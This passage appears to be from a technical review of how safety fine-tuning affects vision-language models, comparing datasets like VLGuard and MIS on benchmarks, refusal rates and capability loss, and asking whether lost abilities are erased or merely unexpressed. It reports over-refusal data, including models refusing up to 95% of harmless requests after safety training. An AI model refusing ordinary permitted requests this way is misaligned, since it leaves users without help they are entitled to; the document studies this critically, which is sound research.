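MuirBench also accounts for about two thirds of MIRage's gain over the starting model, and nearly all of the improvement on MuirBench appeared only when training included the 500 general examples. Ding and colleagues don't report a model trained on those 500 examples alone, so the gain could come from practice with multiple images and have little to do with reasoning about safety.

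Results were similar for three other VLMs. MIRage raised the five-test average by 0.43 points for Qwen2-VL, 0.59 for MiniCPM-V 2.6 and 0.69 for LLaVA-OneVision, with the largest gain on MuirBench each time. But scores on MMStar, which has one image per question, fell by between 0.6 and 1.0 points for all three models. Relabelled VLGuard lowered their five-test averages by 2.30, 0.15 and 0.53 points respectively, so even with simple inputs the loss was sometimes negligible.

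After training on text-only safety data, MiniCPM-V's MMMU score fell from 46.00% to 4.33%, one of the largest drops in these experiments. The drop most likely came from the model starting to answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, not from a loss of ability. The new score is far below what guessing would give, and the model's other scores fell by less than 5 points.

### The cost in harmless cases

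Ding and colleagues' claim that their training preserves general abilities "without any trade-offs" fits the average benchmark scores but not the results on harmless requests. After training with MIRage, InternVL2.5's accuracy on MSSBench's safe situations fell from 99.67% to 87.67%, about the same as after training on relabelled VLGuard.

Some of the failures were helpful answers that also contained a warning, which MSSBench counts as an error in a safe situation. In one example, a user asks how to improve their tennis grip and attaches a picture of a young child on a court. The model offers six tips, but addresses them to an adult looking after the child and recommends knee pads and wrist guards. Marking the answer wrong for its safety advice seems harsh, but the answer is less useful to someone who asked about their own grip.

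Refusals also increased, so warnings don't explain all of the change. On MOSSBench's 300 harmless requests, InternVL2.5's refusal rate rose from 5.67% to 20.33% after MIRage, or about 44 more refusals. The new rate is still far lower than after training on the original VLGuard and somewhat lower than after text-only training.

The four models trained with MIRage also show a fairly regular trade-off on MSSBench. The table gives the change in accuracy in points.

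| Model | Unsafe situations | Safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | +37.00 | −12.00 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +27.97 | −4.98 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +24.34 | −4.34 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | +12.33 | −1.00 |

The models that improved most in unsafe situations also lost the most in safe ones. Every model gained at least three points for each point it lost, so the trade is worthwhile if the two kinds of error matter equally. But most real requests are harmless, so a small increase in errors on them could affect more users than a large improvement on unsafe ones.

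After MIRage training, even InternVL2.5 handled only 40% of the unsafe situations correctly, but its attack success rate on the MIS test sets fell from at least 76% to less than 0.3%. Those tests came from the same generation process as the training data, so they probably overstate how well the training carries over to other requests.

### Tests of everyday hazards

Later benchmarks have tested this with ordinary accidents, which are rare in MIS. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaLAD, a set of 2,013 real photographs and requests in which only the photograph reveals whether there is a danger. In one example, a person planning a 60-kilometre bicycle ride asks for suggestions about their gear, and the photograph shows that they have no helmet. A refusal counts as wrong. To score, the model must point out and explain the risk in an unsafe example, and help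 with the request in a safe one.

Lou and colleagues trained three VLMs on VLGuard and on MIS, then tested them on 400 of the examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on safe and unsafe examples.

| Model | Before, safe / unsafe | VLGuard, safe / unsafe | MIS, safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 94.0 / 32.0 | 54.5 / 29.5 | 94.5 / 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0 / 33.0 | 94.5 / 43.5 | 100.0 / 39.0 |
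| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 97.5 / 28.5 | 95.5 / 19.0 | 99.5 / 37.0 |

MIS training did not reduce accuracy on safe examples in any of the three models, which supports the claim that reasoned labels avoid over-refusal. Accuracy on unsafe examples rose by 6.0 and 8.5 points in two models and fell by 7.5 in Llama. With about 200 unsafe examples, the margin of error on each score is roughly 7 points, so the direction of these changes is uncertain. Qwen2.5-VL did better on unsafe examples after training on VLGuard than on MIS, so reasoned labels don't always give better warnings.

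Lou and colleagues read the failed answers and found that the VLGuard-trained models often said they couldn't assist. The MIS-trained models answered but often missed the danger. The training data may be partly responsible, since it consists mostly of crime, violence and other serious harm, which gives a model little practice in noticing hazards such as a missing helmet. Lack of knowledge is a less likely cause, because representative models correctly answered more than 80% of multiple-choice questions about the same hazards in a separate text-only test.

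*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by spreading the evidence over a conversation. Its 195 conversations each have three or four user turns. In one, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later asks about slicing tomatoes on the same board, which now looks empty, so the model has to remember the chicken. Claude Opus 5.5, which also acted as the judge, and GPT-6 Sol each handled more than 92% of the conversations safely, so current models can do this task well.

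Deng and colleagues also tested whether safety training helped two much weaker models, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. Besides VLGuard and MIS, they used Think-in-Safety, which fine-tunes a model on written thought processes about safety. All figures are percentages of conversations.

| Training | Instruct, safe | Instruct, helpful | Thinking, safe | Thinking, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
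| None | 2.91 | 3.93 | 6.15 | 8.38 |
| VLGuard | 1.88 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| MIS | 1.20 | 2.05 | 1.88 | 2.22 |
| Think-in-Safety | 7.86 | 6.15 | 7.69 | 5.98 |

MIS lowered both scores on both models, but the scores started so low that they could not fall much further. The drop in safety was about three conversations out of 195 for the Instruct model and about eight for the Thinking model. These results are decent evidence that MIS does not teach a small model to track risks through a conversation, but weak evidence that it makes a small model less safe.

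The helpfulness score is also a poor measure of general ability. It was within 7 points of the safety score for all 16 models in the main test, so the judge evidently gave little credit for advice that overlooked the hazard. A model's helpfulness score could fall while the model remained just as good at reading charts or solving equations.

### When reasoned labels still cause large losses

Think-in-Safety did better than MIS on DailySafe, but it caused severe losses elsewhere. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites MOSSBench results in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% of the harmless requests before safety training, 95% after VLGuard and 64% after Think-in-Safety. Reasoned training data led to fewer refusals than VLGuard, but still roughly tripled the original rate.

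The figures come from *SafeGRPO*, in which Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the two models as baselines for their reinforcement learning method. They also measured general ability. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the first row.

| Test of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Before | After VLGuard | After Think-in-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSSBench (harmless requests refused) | 21.00 | 95.00 | 64.00 |
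| ScienceQA | 91.92 | 5.60 | 39.51 |
| IconQA (questions about simple diagrams) | 87.70 | 9.00 | 49.50 |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 60.00 | 20.10 | 58.90 |
| MM-Vet | 62.89 | 30.92 | 48.99 |
| POPE (whether an object is in the picture) | 87.40 | 19.20 | 63.20 |
| Average of the five general tests | 77.98 | 16.94 | 52.02 |

A drop of 61 points is far larger than any Ding and colleagues found with VLGuard. Much of the drop can't be lost knowledge, because POPE consists of yes-or-no questions and a model that guessed would get about half of them right. Rong and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answer format, because the trained models often left out the marker that the tests require around the final answer. Refusals probably contributed as well, but Rong and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers were refusals and how many were only in the wrong format.

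They also describe their VLGuard baseline as standard fine-tuning and don't mention adding reasoning to the training answers. If the answers had none, the model was learning to skip the reasoning it normally writes before an answer. MiMo-VL, whose VLGuard data did include generated reasoning, lost about 20 points. The tests and models differ, but the gap suggests that leaving out the reasoning made the loss larger.

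Think-in-Safety does include such thoughts, so its 26-point loss needs another explanation. The losses vary widely across models and benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 52 points on ScienceQA but only 1 on MathVista, which also requires reasoning about pictures. The 4-billion version lost 10 points on ScienceQA, 8 on MathVista and 54 on POPE, which asks simple yes-or-no questions. A general weakening of reasoning would be unlikely to lower POPE scores in both models while leaving mathematics almost unchanged in one. Changes in answer format fit the pattern better, although nobody has rescored the answers to check.

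Shayegani and colleagues cite these figures to show that their own training causes comparatively little over-refusal. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests for a location in an image, such as where someone could take drugs unnoticed. Its refusal rate on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. The increase was much smaller than in Rong and colleagues' baselines, but the comparison is loose because the starting models and judges were different.

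The mixture of training data was also very different, with at most 300 refusals against at least 1,400 harmless examples and another 1,548 that taught the model to locate objects. Shayegani and colleagues made many of the harmless examples by giving requests to the starting model and keeping its answer only if it complied and found the right target. When they removed all examples in ordinary question form, both safe and unsafe, the MOSSBench refusal rate rose to 55.0%, even though plenty of harmless location requests remained. Harmless examples therefore seem to prevent unnecessary refusals mainly for the kinds of request they contain.

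In the same work, Shayegani and colleagues found that the form of a refusal affects how much ability the model loses. They removed every training example with real coordinates and tested whether the model could still point to ordinary objects. When the refusals were plain text, its success rate fell from 65.5% to 6.7%. When the refusals kept the usual output structure, with a dummy box in place of a real location, the rate was 52.5%. Neither set of refusals taught the model to locate anything, so most of the difference must come from whether the refusals trained it to keep writing coordinates.

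### Answers in the model's own words

Experiments on text-only reasoning models also raise the question of who should write reasoned labels. Huang and colleagues found that training on long written-out reasoning lowered s1.1-32B's scores far less than training on direct refusals, but left the model giving many more harmful answers. On the smaller s1.1-7B, however, Xie and colleagues found that training on R1-ACT's reasoned answers lowered accuracy almost as much as training on direct refusals. A third dataset, STAR-1, whose answers reason from written safety policies, did much less damage, lowering average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 40.7%.

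They suspected that the problem was unfamiliar text. Other models had written most of the answers, so learning to reproduce them pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. Their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model restate each example's reasoning, and then its final answer, in its own words before training on them. A filter replaces a rewrite with the original text if it exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it.

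The table gives results for s1.1-7B in percent. The last two columns give the rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions. The starting model's rate was 55.1%.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 18.5 | 48.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 17.1 | 4.8 |
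| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 40.0 | 39.9 |

Rewriting helped in all three cases, but by very different amounts. The dataset of direct refusals went from the worst reasoning score to the best. This fits the idea that a label does less harm when it resembles what the model would have written anyway. It is hard to explain if a safety label helps mainly through the amount of reasoning in it. Xie and colleagues also found that as they increased the share of rewritten examples, reasoning scores rose and the trained model stayed more similar to the starting one.

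Part of the gain could come from added variety rather than familiarity. The direct refusals all had the same short reasoning pattern, and rewriting each one separately would have broken up that pattern. This would also explain why the uniform R1-ACT traces gained so much more than STAR-1. Having a different model rewrite the data would help separate the two explanations, since the answers would become more varied without becoming more familiar.

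Format probably affects these scores too. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose questions usually have ten options, the model scored 4.3% after training on the original R1-ACT, which is worse than guessing. Even before safety training, it scored 28.7%, about half the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The test allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together, so the reasoning model may have run out of tokens before finishing some answers.

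The idea is relevant to the VLM results because InternVL2.5-78B wrote the reasoned labels that Ding and colleagues used for every model. If familiar wording protects a model's capabilities, those labels should harm InternVL2.5-8B, which belongs to the same family, less than the others. The results don't clearly support this. Training on relabelled VLGuard lowered the five-test average by about 2 points for InternVL2.5 and 2.3 for Qwen2-VL, but by much less for MiniCPM-V and LLaVA-OneVision. However, models in the same family may not write very similarly, and the learning rates also varied. A better test would be to train each VLM on MIS answers it had rewritten in its own words.

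## Whether the ability is gone or only unexpressed

A safety-trained model that scores 17 points lower on a benchmark may have lost some of its ability, or it may still be able to answer the questions but refuse many of them.

### What each explanation predicts

If the ability is gone, accuracy should fall even on the questions the model still answers. If the ability is only unexpressed, accuracy on those questions should hold, and refusals should account for the whole loss. A simple formula connects these quantities:

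$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,a + r\,c$$

Here r is the share of questions the model refuses, a is its accuracy on the rest, and c is the average credit a refusal receives. c is zero if the scoring program marks every refusal wrong, and about 25% on four-option questions if it assigns a random option instead. r can also include answers the program can't read, since they have the same effect as refusals.

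Accuracy on answered questions can mislead if the model refuses mostly hard ones. That accuracy can rise even when the model has become worse at both easy and hard questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 45 right of 50 | 40 right of 50 |
| Hard questions | 18 right of 50 | 6 right of 20, and 30 refused |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 63% | 66% |
| Benchmark score | 63% | 46% |

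The solution is to compare both versions of the model on the same questions. If the 20 hard questions are typical, the starting model would get about 75% of the 70 answered questions right, and the trained model's 66% would be a real loss of about 9 points.

### How many refusals would explain Qwen2-VL's loss

After VLGuard training, Qwen2-VL's score on the multi-image part of MMT-Bench fell from 62.90% to 45.79%. Suppose that the starting model refused nothing and that a stayed at 62.90%. If refusals score zero, then

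$$r = 1 - \frac{45.79}{62.90} \approx 27\%$$

If they receive 25% credit, each refusal costs less, so it takes more of them to produce the same fall:

$$r = \frac{62.90 - 45.79}{62.90 - 25} \approx 45\%$$

The same calculation gives the refusal rates that would explain the other losses from VLGuard.

| Model and benchmark | Score before → after | r if refusals score 0 | r if refusals score 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
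| Qwen2-VL, MMStar | 58.53 → 51.47 | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL, MMMU | 51.00 → 41.56 | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL, MMT-Bench | 62.90 → 45.79 | 27% | 45% |
| InternVL2.5, MMT-Bench | 60.70 → 58.68 | 3% | 6% |

Ding and colleagues do not report how often the models refused questions on these benchmarks. Their refusal rates on MSSBench cannot be used instead, because InternVL2.5 refused often there but lost little performance on the general benchmarks.

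Their remark that most of the failed responses began with "I'm sorry" allows a rough check. Qwen2-VL got 54% of the MMT-Bench questions wrong after training. If more than half of those failures were apologies, the model refused at least 27% of all questions, which is enough to explain the whole loss if refusals score zero. But the remark is unlikely to apply to every model and benchmark. For InternVL2.5 on MMT-Bench, it would mean the model refused more than 20% of the questions and got about 74% of the rest right, compared with 61% before training. The model would have to refuse mainly questions it would have got wrong anyway.

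### What credit a refusal receives

Ding and colleagues scored the general benchmarks with two evaluation toolkits, including VLMEvalKit. To score a multiple-choice question, VLMEvalKit first looks for an option's letter or text in the response (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *VLMEvalKit*). If that fails, it can use a language model to pick the option closest in meaning. An apology isn't close to any option, so a language model that had to choose one might occasionally pick the right letter by chance.

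*MMBench* (2023), a benchmark with a similar two-step procedure, avoids this problem. The language model must return "Z" when a response differs significantly from all the options, and since Z is never the correct answer, a refusal should score zero. Users can also run VLMEvalKit without a language model. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the program then uses only exact matching, so an apology that contains no option letter should also score zero.

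One of Ding and colleagues' results suggests that unreadable answers scored close to zero. After text-only safety training, MiniCPM-V 2.6 scored 4.33% on MMMU, which is far too low for each unreadable answer to have earned 25% credit. The refusal rate needed to explain Qwen2-VL's loss is therefore probably closer to 27% than to 45%, although the program may not score every kind of unreadable answer the same way.

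A below-chance score can also be used to estimate the minimum share of responses that were refusals or in the wrong format. The Qwen3-VL model that Rong and colleagues trained on VLGuard scored 19.20% on POPE's yes-or-no questions. If such responses scored zero and the model was right at least half the time when it gave a readable answer, as it would be by guessing, then at least about 62% of its responses were refusals or in the wrong format. This explains the low score, but not how many of those questions the model could have answered correctly.

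### Abstaining while the image still has an effect

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, studied what happens inside a model when it declines to answer. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna-7B and Phi-3-Vision on 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: POPE, VQA-v2 and GQA. The last two consist of general questions about photographs. Each model received every image and question twice, once with an ordinary instruction to answer and once with an instruction to be cautious and abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible.

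The table gives the share of questions on which each model abstained under the cautious instruction.

| Model | VQA-v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32% | 28% | 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13% | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 44% | 40% | 36% |

(The paper labels these figures as percentages but prints them as 0.32, 0.28 and so on. They must be proportions, because elsewhere in the paper they and the shares of correct and incorrect answers add up to about 1.) With the ordinary instruction, Phi-3-Vision abstained on 4% to 7% of the questions, and the other two models never abstained.

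To find out whether the image still affected a model that abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred it heavily and measured the change in the model's first output token:

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{blurred}}$$

Here z is the logit, or raw score before conversion to a probability, that layer l gives to the first token the model wrote when it saw the clear image. If blurring the image does not change z, V is zero. In all three models, V showed that the image still influenced z when the model abstained. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the model can still "see" the answer while refusing to give it.

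This conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. When a model abstains, its first token is the start of the refusal, such as "Not" in "Not visible". The measurement therefore shows that the image affects the refusal, but not that the model has computed the correct answer. Measuring the logit of the correct answer would be a more direct test. The paper's appendix also reports that the image's influence on abstentions weakened in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6.

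The abstention rates have a problem too, because Gupta and Chakraborty identified abstentions by searching for phrases such as "not visible" and "unclear". In one of their POPE examples, Qwen3-VL was asked whether there was a car in the image. It answered "No" under the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one. The replies mean much the same thing, but only the second counts as an abstention, which could account for some of Qwen3-VL's high abstention rate on POPE.

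Suppressing the internal signals associated with refusal restored many correct answers. But on POPE, a yes-or-no test, about half of the answers Qwen3-VL regained were wrong, which is no better than guessing. Some of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty.

The study used a prompt to make the model cautious, which is its main limitation as evidence about capability loss. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't erase an ability, and the model could answer the same questions once the instruction was removed. The study shows that refusals can hide an ability, but safety fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could also erase one.

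### Hidden and erased facts in language models

Experiments on text-only models have tested more directly whether fine-tuning erases what a model knows. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) as showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

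Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether an ability was gone by retraining the model instead of using a new prompt. They created 200,000 fictional people with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

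Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model still had the old facts by briefly retraining it on half of the old questions and testing it on the other half. The two halves had no facts in common, so the retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but couldn't teach it the facts it needed for the test. If the model had lost those facts, its accuracy would have been close to zero. Accuracy was nearly 100% when they retrained the model after its first 150 steps on the new people, and still 96% when they retrained it after all of its training on them. The drop to 10% was therefore almost entirely a loss of access to the facts, which they call "spurious forgetting".

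They found something similar with safety behaviour. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a test set, but after ten rounds of training on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then raised its refusal rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with fictional people, because ten examples might be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it.

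Palit and colleagues explain how a model can lose access to facts without losing the facts themselves. In their simplified model, a vector called a key represents the subject of each fact:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here μ is common to all the facts, e_i is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A weight matrix turns each key into a hidden state h, from which the model reads out the answer. When the model trains only on new facts, the hidden state of an old fact a moves at a rate of approximately

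$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states of the new facts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so all the old facts move together. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, this common shift favours that part, and old answers from elsewhere stop winning. The differences between the old facts, which identify their answers, are still there.

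Normalization, which scales every hidden state to the same length, makes the effect stronger. If the part of a hidden state specific to a fact has length σ, and the common shift is perpendicular to it with length s, then the fact-specific part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the total length after normalization. This fraction is 1 with no shift and about 0.32 when the shift is three times as long as the fact-specific part. The shift shrinks the fact-specific part for new facts too. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it can lower its loss by reducing the shift, which restores the old facts without further practice on them.

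Palit and colleagues found this pattern in a small transformer trained on fictional biographies. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. When they subtracted the part of the change shared across facts from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact, which kept accumulating. They regard this decline as real forgetting.

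Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. When it learned random facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When it learned the manufacturers of real products instead, its recall of old facts didn't recover, even once it knew every new one. They suggest that the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training didn't undo it. Most of the old facts were still in the model, though. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

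A similar shift could explain some of the losses in VLMs, although neither Zheng and colleagues nor Palit and colleagues tested any VLMs. Nearly all of VLGuard's unsafe examples have an apology as their answer, much as the new facts in these experiments have answers from one part of the vocabulary. An apology is also useful for almost every unsafe example, so the real-products case may be the closer match. If so, more training on the same refusals probably would not bring the other answers back. General data would help by adding other kinds of answers, which pull the hidden states in different directions. In the simplified model, new answers from the whole vocabulary prevented the collapse but still caused gradual forgetting.

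Palit and colleagues also found that higher learning rates deepened the collapse, so the especially large losses in some VLMs trained at high learning rates may be partly reversible. But their simplified model is deliberately extreme, and they studied only one pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B.

### The case for real forgetting in VLMs

Refusals are unlikely to explain every loss. After text-only safety training, LLaVA-1.5-13B still responded appropriately to 98.33% of MSSBench's safe requests but lost 4.11 points on MMT-Bench. After the mixed VLGuard recipe, it responded appropriately to 97.67% and lost 13.11 points. The model could still have refused MMT-Bench questions, but there is no evidence that it did. A change in answer format or a real loss of ability seems more likely.

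Several results that look like recovery are also consistent with forgetting. Training Qwen2-VL on reasoned labels avoided nearly all of its loss on MMT-Bench, but the better score came from a separately trained model, so it doesn't show that the apologizing model still had the ability. Training on apologies may have damaged the weights more than training on reasoned labels did. Merging a trained model's weights with the original ones is weak evidence for a similar reason, since merging can restore information that the trained model had lost.

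LLaVA-OneVision's recovery is better evidence, because the same model regained all but 2.5 points of its lost score while learning an unrelated skill. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the facts that retraining failed to bring back were also a small share of the total. The evidence so far suggests that sudden, large drops mostly happen because a model loses access to abilities it still has, and that real forgetting is smaller and slower. However, most of this evidence comes from factual recall in text-only models.

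Skills such as arithmetic or reading charts are harder to test than facts. Retraining a model on half of a set of arithmetic problems would give it practice for the other half, so a high score afterwards wouldn't prove that the skill had survived. A fairer test would retrain the model on something that teaches only the form of an answer. For a VLGuard-trained Qwen2-VL, that might be a few hundred very easy questions about pictures, each answered with a letter. If the MMT-Bench score then returned to about 63%, the ability must have survived the VLGuard training, because easy questions couldn't have taught the model to compare several images. If the model stopped refusing but still scored well below 63%, the remaining gap would be good evidence of forgetting.

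## Training methods that lose less ability

Developers can try to prevent capability loss by adding general data, changing what the training rewards, or limiting which weights it updates. They can also repair a model after training by mixing its weights with the original ones.

### Mixing in general data

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes examples from a model's earlier training into the new data. If a share m of the examples is general data, the average loss is

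$$L(\theta) = (1-m)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + m\,L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

where L_new is the loss on the alignment examples and L_gen is the loss on the general ones. A change that makes ordinary answers less likely now raises L_gen, so training avoids it unless the gain on the alignment examples is larger.

Replay in the strict sense needs the model's original data, which developers often keep private. One substitute is to give ordinary requests to the starting model and train on its own answers, as Shayegani and colleagues did for many of their harmless examples. If the answers y are random samples from the starting model π₀, the expected loss for a request x is

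$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H(\pi_0) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

H measures how varied the starting model's answers are, and training can't change it. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the current model's answers have moved from the starting model's, so it is zero at the start. Training on the starting model's own answers therefore has no average effect until the model begins to drift, and then it pulls the model back. Training on answers that someone else wrote moves the model towards a new style from the first step.

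Text-only examples also help preserve language skills during visual instruction tuning. Ratzlaff and colleagues cite VILA, an open VLM from 2023, among earlier models whose developers found that text-only data, or documents that mix text and images, limited the loss. The share of text-only data varies widely between models. Li and colleagues count 518,000 text instructions among the 1.23 million training examples of mPLUG-Owl2, another VLM from 2023, or 42%. Text-only examples made up 6% of LLaVA-1.5's data and about a third of Qwen3-VL's fine-tuning data. mPLUG-Owl2 did well on text benchmarks, but it also processes images and text along partly separate paths, so its results can't be attributed to its data alone.

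General data can also make safety training less effective. SafeLLaVA-7B is a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on 10,215 examples from the HoliSafe safety dataset and on ordinary LLaVA examples without refusals. It has a small extra module that classifies images by type of harm. Its developers kept the safety data fixed and varied the number of ordinary examples.

| Ordinary examples added | Share of all examples (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
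|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 33 | 14.1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| 15,000 | 59 | 19.2 | 0.1 |

Adding 15,000 ordinary examples lowered the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.9 points and raised the attack success rate by 8.8. These figures may understate the benefit of the ordinary data. The model already refused few harmless requests, perhaps because HoliSafe includes some, so the rate had little room to fall. The refusal test also resembles the training data, and the results for models trained on VLGuard showed that such a test is a poor guide to how a model handles requests written by others. Zong and colleagues found a far larger benefit on XSTest, where 5,000 general examples roughly doubled the share of harmless questions that LLaVA answered.

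The experiment doesn't include general benchmarks, so it measures the drawback of adding ordinary examples but not how much ability they preserved. The developers chose 10,000 for the final model, which averaged 52.4% on four image benchmarks, against 52.3% for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they applied a similar recipe to newer models, average scores fell slightly, by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B. Some individual scores fell further, including Qwen's on MMStar (4.2 points) and Gemma's on MMMU (4.9 points). An even mixture may therefore keep the average nearly unchanged while some skills still decline.

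### Preference training and its reference model

Direct preference optimization changes the objective instead of the mixture. For an image and request x, with a better answer y_w and a worse one y_l, the DPO loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the trained model favours the better answer more strongly than the reference model did.

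SFT keeps raising the probability of every token in the target answer until it is near 1. DPO's gradient on a pair is scaled by one minus the σ term, so it shrinks once the model clearly separates the two answers. The σ term starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 when the bracket is about 22 with β = 0.1, or about 4.4 with β = 0.5. Training can therefore settle closer to the reference model when β is larger.

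However, the reference model in DPO doesn't ensure that the trained model stays close to it. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios for the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely while some third answer becomes more likely. DPO limits how strongly each pair affects training, which is a weaker guarantee than preserving the model's overall behaviour.

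### Five thousand image questions, four methods

Li and colleagues compared DPO with three kinds of SFT on LLaVA-1.5-13B. They used about 5,000 questions, half about scientific graphs and half from a set designed to stop models describing objects that aren't there. LLaVA generated four answers to each question, and Google's Gemini rated every answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

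For DPO, the better answer was the one with the highest total, and the worse one had to score at least 2 points lower. Rejection sampling used the same ratings but applied ordinary SFT to the best answer of the four. SteerLM, another form of SFT, added a description of the desired quality to each prompt. Standard SFT used answers that LLaVA had not written. (The paper's method section says that Gemini wrote them, while a table caption says that they came from the original question sets.)

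| Training after LLaVA-1.5-13B | Source of answers | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | MM-Vet | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.99 | 79.3 | 36.3 | 67.4 |
| Standard SFT | Outside LLaVA | 5.01 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 65.4 |
| SteerLM | LLaVA | 5.70 | 68.8 | 35.2 | 65.1 |
| Rejection sampling | LLaVA | 6.22 | 74.9 | 38.0 | 67.6 |
| DPO | LLaVA | 6.73 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 66.8 |

Standard SFT lowered scores by almost one point on MT-Bench and 29.1 points on AlpacaEval, although both tests are text-only and all the training questions came with images. DPO raised both scores and lowered the score on MMBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions about pictures, by only 0.6 points.

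The gap between standard SFT and DPO overstates the effect of the training objective. Standard SFT used a learning rate of 0.0004, eight times DPO's 0.00005, and trained on answers from another source. Li and colleagues also tuned the DPO settings on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images, but reused settings from LLaVA's original training for SFT. SFT with a lower learning rate might have lost much less ability.

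Standard SFT and rejection sampling are a fairer comparison because they used the same questions, loss function and learning rate. Training on LLaVA's own best answers instead of Gemini's raised MT-Bench by 1.21 points and AlpacaEval by 24.7. Some of the gain may come from Gemini selecting good answers, but the answers Gemini wrote were presumably good too. The result fits Xie and colleagues' finding that safety data did less damage to text-only models when the model had first restated it in its own words.

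After rejection sampling, the AlpacaEval score was still 4.4 points below the starting model's, so familiar answers did not prevent every loss. DPO did better with the same pool of answers, but at the lower learning rate, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is due to the objective.

Li and colleagues also tested whether Gemini's ratings mattered by randomly swapping the better and worse answers in some pairs. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.73 with no swaps to 6.35 with a quarter of the pairs swapped, 6.26 with half and 5.99 with three quarters. They reasonably take this steady decline as proof that the ratings carry a real signal. But with half the pairs swapped, the ratings hold no information on average, and the score was still 0.27 above LLaVA's original 5.99. That could be noise, or part of DPO's gain may come from something other than the preferences. DPO at these settings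 seems fairly harmless, since the score did not fall below the original even with three quarters of the pairs swapped.

The preference data also improved a smaller model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Trained on pairs that the 13B model had written, it rose from 5.87 to 6.23 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 6.17 of its language model, Vicuna-7B. Questions about graphs and missing objects are very unlikely to have retaught either model to write essays or solve riddles. Li and colleagues suggest that preference training mostly adjusts how a model presents what it already knows. If so, the visual training had hidden some of Vicuna's skill rather than erased it.

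### Distance from the starting model

Training a model on its own answers may cause less forgetting because it requires a smaller change to the model. On this view, forgetting grows with the distance between the trained model and the starting one, which researchers usually measure as the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions.

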